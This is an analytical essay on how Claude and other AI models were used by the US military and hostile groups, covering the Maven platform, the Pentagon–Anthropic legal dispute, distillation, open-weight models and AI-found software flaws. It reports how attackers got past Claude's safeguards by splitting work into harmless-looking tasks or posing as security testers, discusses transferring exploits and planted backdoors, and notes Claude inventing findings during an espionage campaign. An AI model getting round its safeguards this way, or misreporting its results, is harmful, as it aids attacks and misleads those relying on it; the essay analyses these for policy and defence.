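The strikes on Iran began on 28 February 2026. The Business Times' *Claude AI helped bomb Iran. But how, exactly?* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Nobody has disclosed what those terms meant in practice. Claude may have suggested places to strike, or only summarised reports for the analysts who did.

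A named official has confirmed at least that the military used Anthropic's products. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that it would take more than a month to start replacing the Anthropic products then in use in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

The platform was probably the Maven Smart System, which the data analytics company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026) says that a second Palantir product inside Maven lets analysts ask a language model questions about military data in ordinary language. The Soufan Center infers Claude's use there from earlier operations and Palantir's contracts. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) states outright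 that Maven integrates Claude. It cites reports that the Pentagon used AI to recommend, locate and rank hundreds of targets in Iran, and to assess whether striking them was legal.

Startmag, citing The Washington Post, reports that up to 1,000 targets were struck with Maven's help in the first 24 hours. This figure does not measure Claude's contribution, because Maven also contains image recognition and other software. The Brennan Center cites reports that in 2024 Maven's algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time in good weather and 30 per cent in snow. Maven could therefore misidentify a target before a language model was involved.

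### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded access for all lawful purposes. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), tension between them grew after the military used Claude in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether Claude had been used in the operation.

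Anthropic called the question routine, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, took it as a warning. He feared that American troops would be left at risk if the software failed or "some refusal happened" in the next operation (Fortune, 2026).

On 27 February, President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products, but the strikes that began the next day still used Claude. It was hard to remove because many of Maven's prompts and workflows had been built with it, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026).

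Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, and Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains why the courts ruled in opposite ways. The first law applies only to sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and a judge in San Francisco ruled in August that enforcing contract terms in good faith is neither. The second law covers any person who may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the company's motive.

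Under that reading, a declared restriction falls into the same legal category as a hidden backdoor. Both can make a model fail to do what a commander asks, but a commander who knows about a restriction can plan around it.

Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse still thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

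The Pentagon has replaced Claude in most of its classified work. On 10 September, Michael said about 90 per cent of that work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved "months ago", Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Maven's users now have versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. The ban does not cover the whole government. In December, Anthropic made a cybersecurity model available to vetted security teams in the US public sector, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

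### The group that tracked US ships

The known details of the Iranian use come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). An Iran-linked group used Claude to write software that collected public data and compiled it into handbooks with recommendations for targeting US naval forces in the region. The sources included captions on military photographs, the identifying signals that ships and aircraft broadcast, commercial satellite images and websites that disclose naval movements. The group also had Claude list published flaws in shipboard equipment.

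Anthropic does not claim that the group broke into a US network or saw anything secret. The group used Claude through an account, although Anthropic does not offer Claude in Iran. According to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*, people can easily get around such blocks with foreign phone numbers and software that hides their location. This is a general remark, and Anthropic has not explained how this group got its account.

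The same account was also used to work on software for Iranian state systems, including parts of a surveillance platform that both recognises number plates and intercepts mobile phone identifiers. This work suggests a link to the state, but Anthropic does not attribute the naval work to Iran's armed forces.

Anthropic banned the account, developed new ways to detect similar activity and passed information to government authorities. It does not disclose how it found the group or whether anyone used the handbooks in an attack. It gives only a date range for all the cases it describes, December 2025 to August 2026. The group may have used Claude before the war, or after Maven had moved to other models, so the two uses may not have overlapped.

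Anthropic benefits from appearing vigilant, and outsiders cannot check its account without its records. But parts of the account embarrass the company, because Claude helped build the software and compile the handbooks before Anthropic stopped the work. A Pentagon official told CBS News that the department does not discuss intelligence matters.

### What sharing a model could change

Five possible effects of shared use need different evidence:

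| Effect | What the case shows | What is only possible |
|---|---|---|
| Each side gains similar abilities | Both sides used Claude to turn scattered information into material for targeting | Iran's gain changed the fighting |
| An adversary can study the model's errors | An Iran-linked group could use Claude extensively | The group looked for errors that would matter to Central Command |
| An exploit may transfer to the military version | Nothing | An exploit found on public Claude worked in Maven |
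| The developer can observe and cut off a hostile user | Anthropic found the account and banned it | The ban ended the group's work |
| Neither side can assume that the other lacks the tool | The press has reported both uses | Either side changed its plans as a result |

### Similar abilities with unequal information

Central Command could give Claude classified intelligence inside a platform designed for military planning, whereas the Iran-linked group had public data and software it had built itself. Nikita Shah of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told CBS News that such models help adversaries do what they already do faster. Sam Bresnick of CSET thought the United States still had the better picture of the battlefield but that others were catching up.

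The side with fewer analysts probably gains more from the same model. Suppose useful facts about a fleet are scattered among 100,000 public items and one person can read 500 a day. That person needs 200 days to read them all, while a ship at 15 knots can travel 360 nautical miles in one day. Software that finishes the search within hours may find a ship's position while it is still correct. Other information, such as which websites reveal naval movements, stays useful for months, so a slower search would also have found it in time.

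The weapons cases in Anthropic's account suggest a limit to what a model adds. One group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and test-fired one. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic observes that the groups developing weapons already had expertise and hardware. Claude replaced some of their programmers, but a country without rockets would have gained much less.

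### Studying the model's errors

Scientific American notes that every AI model "fails in its own characteristic ways". Military staff learn these weaknesses through daily work. An adversary with an account can learn them too, for example by giving the model conflicting reports about an invented ship and noting which it treats as true, or by rewording a document until the model misses the important sentence. He loses little when an attempt fails.

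According to Anthropic, an AI laboratory searched Claude systematically for weaknesses by sending more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would make Claude disclose its internal reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, but the laboratory used the successful ones in a larger campaign. It wanted training data and was not trying to cause military mistakes. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the group interested in US ships tested Claude in this way.

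An adversary who tested Claude would still not know what Central Command asks, and cannot see Maven's prompts, its classified data or the form in which analysts receive the answers. He might learn, for example, that Claude gives too much weight to official-looking documents, but Maven's prompts may already include an instruction to distrust them.

### Whether an exploit transfers to the military version

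PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that, according to the appeals court's record, Claude refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents or intercepted descriptions of violence. Anthropic built a separate version, Claude Gov, to handle more of this national security work. An exploit that makes the public version refuse a task, for instance by adding violent language to a document, might therefore fail against Claude Gov. An exploit that misleads the public version about the facts is more likely to work on both, because changing what a model refuses does not protect it from false information.

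Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that armies increase their exposure to attack when they adapt commercial models. Adversaries can query the public model that the military one is built on, and can extract some of its training data or copy its behaviour even if the developer keeps the parameters secret. They conclude that armies may need to insulate military AI from commercial models altogether. They explain why an exploit found on a public model could plausibly work on its military version, but they did not test one on both.

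Experiments on simpler systems have had mixed results on whether an attack developed on one model works against another. RAND's attacks on tiny images still worked when the attacker had only a substitute for the target model. The program that beat KataGo seldom beat other Go programs without retraining, but people who had learned its method did beat them. So an exploit that a person can explain may transfer better than one fitted closely to a single model.

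For language models, the closest evidence comes from studies of whether flaws survive further training. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived, but much of Graf and colleagues' planted preference did not. A weakness in public Claude could likewise persist in a version adapted for the military or fade during the adaptation. Both teams planted the flaws themselves, and flaws that arise naturally may behave differently.

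Anthropic's account also contains field evidence on both sides of whether an attack that works on one AI system will work on others. A Russian-speaking criminal group found a way to extract secret keys from an AI company's test system, then tried it on about thirty AI companies within four days, with small changes for each. Anthropic does not say how many of these attempts worked. In another case, the Chinese company Zhipu tried to harvest cyber skills from Claude Fable but gave up because of its stronger safeguards. Zhipu turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's model, so success against one Claude model evidently did not guarantee success against the next.

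The condition for a worthwhile attack shows how much depends on the transfer rate. In the starting case, an exploit succeeded half the time, brought a gain of 100 and cost 10 per use. If it also has to transfer, with probability t, the expected gain per use is

0.5 × t × 100 − 10 = 50t − 10

which is positive only if t exceeds 20 per cent. At 6.1 per cent, the attacking program's win rate against the Go program Leela Zero, the adversary would lose about 7 per use, however cheaply he had found the exploit on the public model. The cost of using an exploit differs greatly between attacks, though. Planting a web page costs almost nothing, so a low transfer rate may be enough, while a failed attempt to lure a ship into an ambush could be very expensive.

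The Pentagon and its suppliers could measure the rate directly by collecting exploits that work on a public model, running them on the military version with its real prompts, and counting how many still work. Replacing Claude does not remove the need for this test, because an adversary can open accounts with ChatGPT and Grok too. Michael wants several models mainly so that the armed forces are not stuck with one that falls behind. If analysts gave important questions to two models and compared the answers, an exploit would have to work on both, but using different models for different tasks does not provide this check.

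### What the developer can see and stop

Shared use had one clear defensive advantage in this case. Someone who runs a stolen military model on his own computer can practise unobserved, but the Iran-linked group sent its requests to Anthropic, which could find the account, close it and tell the authorities what the group was looking for. The United States may have learned from this which public sources its enemies use.

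The advantage depends on recognising the activity. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from another Iranian user, but that its safeguards worked less consistently once he split the work into harmless-looking pieces. A request to sort photo captions, for example, does not look like targeting. Under agreements with some business customers, Anthropic also keeps no record of their exchanges, and one platform used such an agreement to hide what its own customers were doing.

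A ban may not last. The operator of that same platform, which served researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, regained access within days. A ban also stops the developer from observing the user. The authorities might learn more if the developer kept watching for another week, but each day of delay would give the group more help.

Anthropic can set limits on a hostile user, and the Pentagon feared similar limits on its own use of Claude. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority opinion that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to prevent national security work. Both an army and its enemies could avoid this dependence by running a model that its developer cannot change or withdraw.

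### Planning against an enemy who has the same tool

Iran could have learned from the foreign press since March 2026 that US Central Command used Claude, and an Iran-linked group's use of it has been public since September. Neither side can therefore safely assume that the other has to sort public information by hand.

This weakens secrecy that depended on the effort needed to piece information together. A single satellite image or a photo caption that names a sailor reveals little, so nobody had a strong reason to withhold either. Once software can combine thousands of such items with little effort, the armed forces have to consider what they reveal together. They can publish less or later, but families, journalists and commercial ships also use some of this information.

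Bresnick expects the US military to respond with many countermeasures. CBS News reviewed one proposal to create AI "personas" that imitate realistic patterns of life and confuse anyone who tracks digital traces. Such personas could mislead an enemy's model, just as a forged cargo record could mislead an American one. They could also mislead US analysts and their AI tools, which read many of the same public sources. A secret register of the personas would help only if every agency that searches public data could consult it.

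### How distillation removes the developer's control

A developer can close an account, but it cannot take back the answers that the account has already received. In distillation, the copier uses pairs of a request x and Claude's answer y to adjust his own model, the student, so as to reduce the average

L = −(1/N) Σ ln q(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where N is the number of pairs and q is the probability that the student gives to Claude's answer. If that probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5 for one pair, its contribution falls from 2.3 to 0.7. Over many pairs, the student becomes more likely to answer as Claude would. It then runs on the copier's own computers, where Anthropic can neither see the requests nor refuse them.

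The student model learns only from the pairs the copier chooses. If the copier collects solved programming tasks and no refusals, nothing in this process teaches the student to refuse. Anthropic says its safeguards do not carry over to distilled models. Its research also found that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. The company explains that the student picks up general reasoning, which applies to many fields.

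The largest campaign Anthropic has reported involves the Chinese company Alibaba. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba, an average of about 1.6 million a day. At the peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 per account. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts, the traffic soon moved to another. Anthropic says Alibaba used the exchanges to train three versions of its Qwen models.

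The count and the attribution are claims by Anthropic, which competes with Alibaba. Jayaprakash (2026), reporting for Reuters, describes them as allegations and includes no statement from Alibaba, which may have responded elsewhere. The number of exchanges also does not measure how much Qwen improved, because that depends on what the exchanges contained and on the rest of Qwen's training.

Anthropic accuses two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of secretly forwarding some customers' requests to Claude and keeping the answers for training. One customer, who Anthropic thinks is probably affiliated with the Chinese military, believed he was using Moonshot's Kimi model to analyse camera footage of a person under surveillance. If the accusation is true, his data went to an American company without his knowledge. Users who deliberately avoid an enemy's model may therefore still be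 using it.

The defences against distillation make copying harder. Anthropic now gives users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the answers less useful for training, and it requires proof of identity from suspicious accounts. A limit on requests would force a copier to open more accounts. With a limit of 100 requests per account per day, the Alibaba campaign would have needed 30,000 accounts at its peak. Such a limit would also hinder honest customers who run large jobs, and it would not affect exchanges already collected.

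### Models that nobody can withdraw

An adversary can use an open-weight model instead of copying Claude if that model is good enough. Its users need no account, and the developer cannot recall their copies. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that some users have switched to open-source models after Anthropic's safeguards or bans hindered them.

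In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a surveillance platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned his account, so he could no longer use Claude for programming, but the finished platform runs on language models installed on local computers, so the ban did not affect it. A Chinese researcher who used Claude to build software for attacking air defences had also connected it to a model on his own network.

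These accounts come from Anthropic, which sells closed models and profits if governments distrust open ones. They also concern surveillance and weapons software, so they do not show whether the Iran-linked naval group moved to a local model after its ban.

How much a ban limits a user depends on how much better Claude is than the best model they can run themselves. A group that needs the newest abilities may lose up to a year's progress, according to estimates reported by Casper and colleagues. But a somewhat older model can do much of the work of collecting and sorting public data, so a group that mainly wants to do that may lose very little. None of the surveillance operations Anthropic describes used its most powerful models.

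Publishing a model's weights also lets the other side study it. If US intelligence learned which open-weight model an Iranian group was using, its specialists could download the same model and look for documents that mislead it. They would have white-box access, which the group did not have to Claude, but they would still have to guess the group's prompts and any later training. The group would have the same access to any open-weight model that the Pentagon adopted to avoid a supplier's restrictions.

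## AI models that find software flaws for attacker and defender

The flaws in shipboard equipment that Claude listed for the Iran-linked group were already public, but newer models can find flaws that nobody has published. This ability threatens police, military and private AI systems even if their learned behaviour is sound, because they run on ordinary software. A face recognition system, for example, needs an operating system, a database, a network connection and a program that decodes video. An intruder who takes control of one of these may be able to switch off the cameras, delete a face from the police list or copy the model.

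Anthropic (2026) keeps a public list of flaws that its models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. The list includes flaws in the Linux operating system, the PostgreSQL database and the encryption software OpenSSL. It also includes flaws in ClamAV and Suricata, two programs that organisations install to detect malicious files and intruders. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a flaw in Caliptra, a chip component meant to let a machine run only approved software. The flaw could have let the machine run unverified software.

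### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the Chinese state sponsored the group, which attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

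The operators chose the targets. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Claude mapped the networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried out stolen logins and sorted the stolen data. The operators decided when to move from exploration to attack, which logins to use and what data to take. In one example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human for two to ten minutes.

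Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, based on the number and speed of the requests. Several requests a second are good evidence that nobody was typing them. But the percentage is hard to interpret when routine scans are counted together with decisions that determine whether an attack succeeds.

There are other reasons for doubt. Anthropic names no victims and gives no technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other security teams could search for in their own records. Readers therefore cannot check the 80 to 90 per cent figure or the link to the Chinese state. Anthropic also sells AI for cyber defence, which the same document recommends. But it admits that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting logins that did not work. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle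 to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic's later cases include attacks on makers of military AI. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes a hacker, apparently aligned with Russian intelligence, who copied the mailboxes of drone component manufacturers and stole the complete software development kit for a drone vision system. If such a kit contains the recognition model, an enemy can develop disguises against it without capturing a drone. In another case, Chinese-speaking operators, some of them undergraduates, had Claude search the software of network devices around the clock. In one month, Claude found more than a dozen possible flaws unknown to the manufacturers.

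These cases also rely on Anthropic's own claims. Separately, Google has confirmed that attackers used an AI-developed exploit for a previously unknown flaw, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*.

### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far models can get in a complete attack. Its main test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

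AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first complete attack by any model. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for a newer version and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5:

| Model | Complete attacks in 10 attempts | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 16 of 32 |
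| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 | 22 of 32 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | – |

Ten attempts are too few to rank the successful models. A model with a true success rate of 45 per cent would complete three or fewer attacks about 27 per cent of the time, and six or more about 26 per cent of the time. However, there is other evidence that the newer version of Mythos Preview was better. It completed 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a second simulation that involves industrial equipment. The first version could not complete that simulation.

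The simulated networks have no defenders, and the model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. If a real network's defenders had a 5 per cent chance of noticing and stopping the attacker at each step, independently of the other steps, the attacker would get through all 32 steps only 19 per cent of the time (0.95^32). A success rate of 60 per cent would then fall to about 12 per cent. The Institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but cannot say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The networks of small police forces without security specialists may resemble the simulated ones more closely than a military headquarters' network does.

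### Early access for defenders

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. Instead, it created Project Glasswing to give selected organisations access so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. The News International's *Project Glasswing explained* lists Microsoft, Apple, Google, Amazon Web Services, the Linux Foundation, Cisco, Nvidia and Broadcom among the members, along with more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic also offered $100 million in usage credits. It later added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association.

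OpenAI also restricts its strongest cyber models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that both companies require organisations to register before using them. In June 2026 OpenAI made its GPT-5.5-Cyber model more capable and more permissive, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The most detailed public figures on what defenders have found are about Anthropic's programme.

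Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the project's first weeks. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

Repairs to open-source software have been much slower. The figures for May come from Anthropic's update and from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and those for November from the dashboard itself:

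| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

People have to check each finding, report it and write a patch, and volunteers maintain much of this software. Some of them asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Many users may not have installed the 629 patches, which would leave the flaws in the software they run.

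Companies fix flaws faster when the code is their own. Customers of an Anthropic security product patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, using a publicly available model. In a passage quoted in Birchtree's *AI thinks different*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claims over 18,000 repairs in the company's own systems. A maker of police cameras or guard robots can repair its own code at a similar pace, but it has to wait for others to repair the open-source components it uses.

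### Doubts about the results

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic asked the public to trust it without giving details. He also rejected the claim that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. The Institute's simulation doesn't settle that point, because it measures how well a model carries out a whole attack, not how many flaws it finds.

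VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger, far fewer than the 629 on its dashboard. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, also found 442 entries in the public catalogue of flaws that it could attribute to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total. It knew of only two that attackers had exploited. This is some evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but most of the findings are still secret, and attacks would also be rare if maintainers usually patched flaws before the details became public.

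Outside security firms confirmed 94 per cent of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. But the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, judged that 19 of the 34 reports they had received from Anthropic's automated scanner did not describe security flaws. They confirmed six as minor flaws and had not yet assessed the other nine. The two results are compatible because the scanner's reports reach maintainers without human review, which leaves the maintainers to check them.

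### How quickly open-weight models catch up

Restricted access helps defenders only until attackers have a comparable model, such as an open-weight one that no developer can withdraw. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. In The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI estimated from these comparisons that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

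*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), likewise found that the model's cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6. The open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full attempt at the Institute's simulation cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These lower prices reduce the search cost C in the condition for a worthwhile attack, although DeepSeek's model got less far in the simulation.

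The Institute warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the leap made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and released its weights after two weeks of tests with security partners, nearly five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic that GLM-5.3 can also build complete exploits by itself. In one test reported by Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

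In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but did not work on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so these results need independent testing. British and American government testers found that another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, was better at developing exploits than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The length of the gap therefore depends on the test and on which open-weight model is available.

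### A timing example

Suppose that defenders learn of a flaw in a camera's software on the day the leading model appears. Attackers find it when an open-weight model catches up g months later, and the camera's owner installs the repair R months after the defenders learned of the flaw. The camera is then exposed for

E = R − g

months, or not at all if R is smaller than g. With R = 12 and the Institute's range of 4 to 7 months for g, the exposure is 5 to 8 months. Faster repair shortens it:

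| Time until the repair is installed | Exposure if open models are 4 months behind | Exposure if they are 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| 9 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| 6 months | 2 months | None |
| 3 months | None | None |

Each month saved in finding the flaw or installing the repair removes a month of exposure, until none is left. If the camera's maker gets access to the leading model three months late and the repair still takes 12 months from then, the camera is exposed for 8 to 11 months.

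The example assumes that nobody exploits the flaw earlier, either by finding it without AI or by misusing the leading model, as the espionage group misused Claude. It also assumes that attackers find the flaw as soon as they have the open-weight model. If they need two more months, the exposure falls to 3 to 6 months. The gap comes from test tasks and simulated networks, and may differ for a particular camera.

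The most doubtful assumption is that attackers learn nothing from a patch. They can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw the patch fixed. If the maker publishes a patch after one month and attackers understand it immediately, a camera that gets the patch in month 12 is exposed for 11 months, however far behind the open-weight models are. The maker can reduce this risk by sending the patch to all its devices at once.

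Disclosure rules raise a similar problem. From January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to repair a serious flaw before it publishes the flaw, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). The company argues that other people's models are increasingly likely to find the same flaw, so keeping it secret for longer offers less protection. It will agree on separate deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown flaws, will also move to 30 days by January 2028. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins fears that maintainers "are just going to burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*.

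### Who gains more

Defenders usually know more about their software than attackers do, and an Anthropic experiment suggests how much this can help. Help Net Security reports that the company tested Claude Mythos 5, a later model, on 21 old bugs in which a program broke one of its own rules. With only the source code, the model found 11 bugs by reviewing the code and 8 by trying to prove it correct. When the researchers also gave it the rule each program was supposed to follow, it found 20 by review and all 21 by attempting a proof.

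The benefit is probably smaller in practice, because the researchers chose the relevant rule for each bug, while a maker looking for unknown flaws has to check every rule. Better models can also work out more of the rules themselves. A newer version, Mythos 5.2, found 15 of the bugs from the source code alone. Some of these results may come from memory, since recent models recognised many of the bugs disclosed before 2025. Attackers can read open-source code too, so keeping source code secret helps only the makers of closed products.

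Defenders can also repair a flaw in every copy of a product, and they can search new code before they sell it. But attackers need only one flaw. Suppose a camera's software has 20 serious flaws and its maker repairs 16 of them. If attackers have an independent 50 per cent chance of finding each of the other four, they have a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.5^4).

But attackers with a similar model will tend to find the same flaws as the maker. The four that remain are the ones the maker's model missed, so attackers may have only a 5 per cent chance of finding each of them. Their chance of finding at least one then falls to about 19 per cent. Anthropic cites evidence that different searchers increasingly find the same flaws as a reason for shorter deadlines. That evidence is also a reason to expect repairs to work, but only on devices that have received them. An old camera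 without the repairs still has all 20 flaws, and attackers can use the published details of 16 of them to find where they are.

Much security equipment is old. SecureWorld's *Alert* quotes an industry commentator who says that owners seldom patch networked security cameras and door controls, and often don't know which devices they have. These models may therefore help a company that updates its browser every few weeks but harm a school with ten-year-old cameras.

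There is also disagreement about whether restricted access helps such owners. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that open-weight models are the greater danger because criminals can run them privately. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai responded to the restrictions by saying that small security teams and open-source developers need strong tools too. If Anthropic and OpenAI do not give a small maker of guard robots access to their restricted models, it would have to use an open-weight model or a weaker public one. Either may find enough flaws to keep the company busy for months.

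Owners can reduce the danger before a patch arrives by putting old cameras on a separate network, blocking connections the cameras do not need and requiring multi-factor authentication. The Institute's simulated attacks began with access to the network, so they do not measure how often these steps would keep an attacker out. A separate network cannot isolate a plate reader completely, because the reader still has to send its scans to a server.

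## Attack or malfunction: what a disabled military AI does to a crisis

If an army's AI fails during a confrontation with another state, the government may have to respond before anyone knows whether an enemy caused the failure, so it risks overreacting to a fault or ignoring an attack. The owner of a broken security camera, by contrast, can usually wait for a technician to find the cause.

*Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study by RAND's European branch for the British Foreign Office, uses five scenarios to illustrate how attacks on AI in armed forces or critical infrastructure could affect strategic stability. RAND's companion study, *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage through force. Scenarios can show how a crisis might get worse, but they do not measure how likely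 that is.

### How a known weakness affects deterrence

RAND found that vulnerabilities in AI systems, real or perceived, undermine the credibility of British defence with adversaries and allies. Suppose an aggressor thinks he has a 30 per cent chance of winning a limited war if the defender's AI works and a 60 per cent chance if it fails. If he believes he has an even chance of disabling it, he puts his overall chance at 45 per cent. That estimate may lead him to start the war even if he is wrong about the AI. An ally who makes the same estimate may doubt that the defender can protect it.

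The War on the Rocks article *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* reports that the British government plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030 and still depends on American technology.

RAND also found that attacks on AI may favour the offence. An aggressor chooses when to attack, so it may need the defender's AI to fail only for the few hours in which its forces advance. Saltini (2024) adds in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* that attacking an AI system often takes less expertise and money than building one. But an invading army also uses AI, which the defender can attack. In an earlier RAND study, Zhang and colleagues judged many attacks that hide objects impractical in the field. The advantage may therefore go to whichever side depends less on its AI, which may be the defender.

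### The same failure on a calm day and in a crisis

Let f be the share of days on which a system fails because of an ordinary fault, and a the share on which an attack causes a failure that looks the same. If both rarely happen on the same day, the chance that a given failure is an attack is

P(attack) = a / (a + f)

All the figures in this table are invented:

| Situation | Days with a fault | Days with an attack | Chance that a failure is an attack |
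|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 2% | 0.1% | about 5% |
| Crisis | 2% | 2% | 50% |
| Crisis in which faults also become more common | 6% | 2% | 25% |

The same failure can justify different responses in a crisis and on a calm day. Suppose that ignoring a real attack does nine times as much harm as taking a needless precaution, such as switching to a backup system. The precaution is worthwhile if the chance of an attack exceeds 10 per cent, so it makes sense in a crisis but not on a calm day. For retaliation, suppose instead that striking an innocent state is nine times as bad as leaving an attack unanswered. The government would then need to be more than 90 per cent sure that the state had attacked, so an unexplained failure does not justify retaliation even in a crisis.

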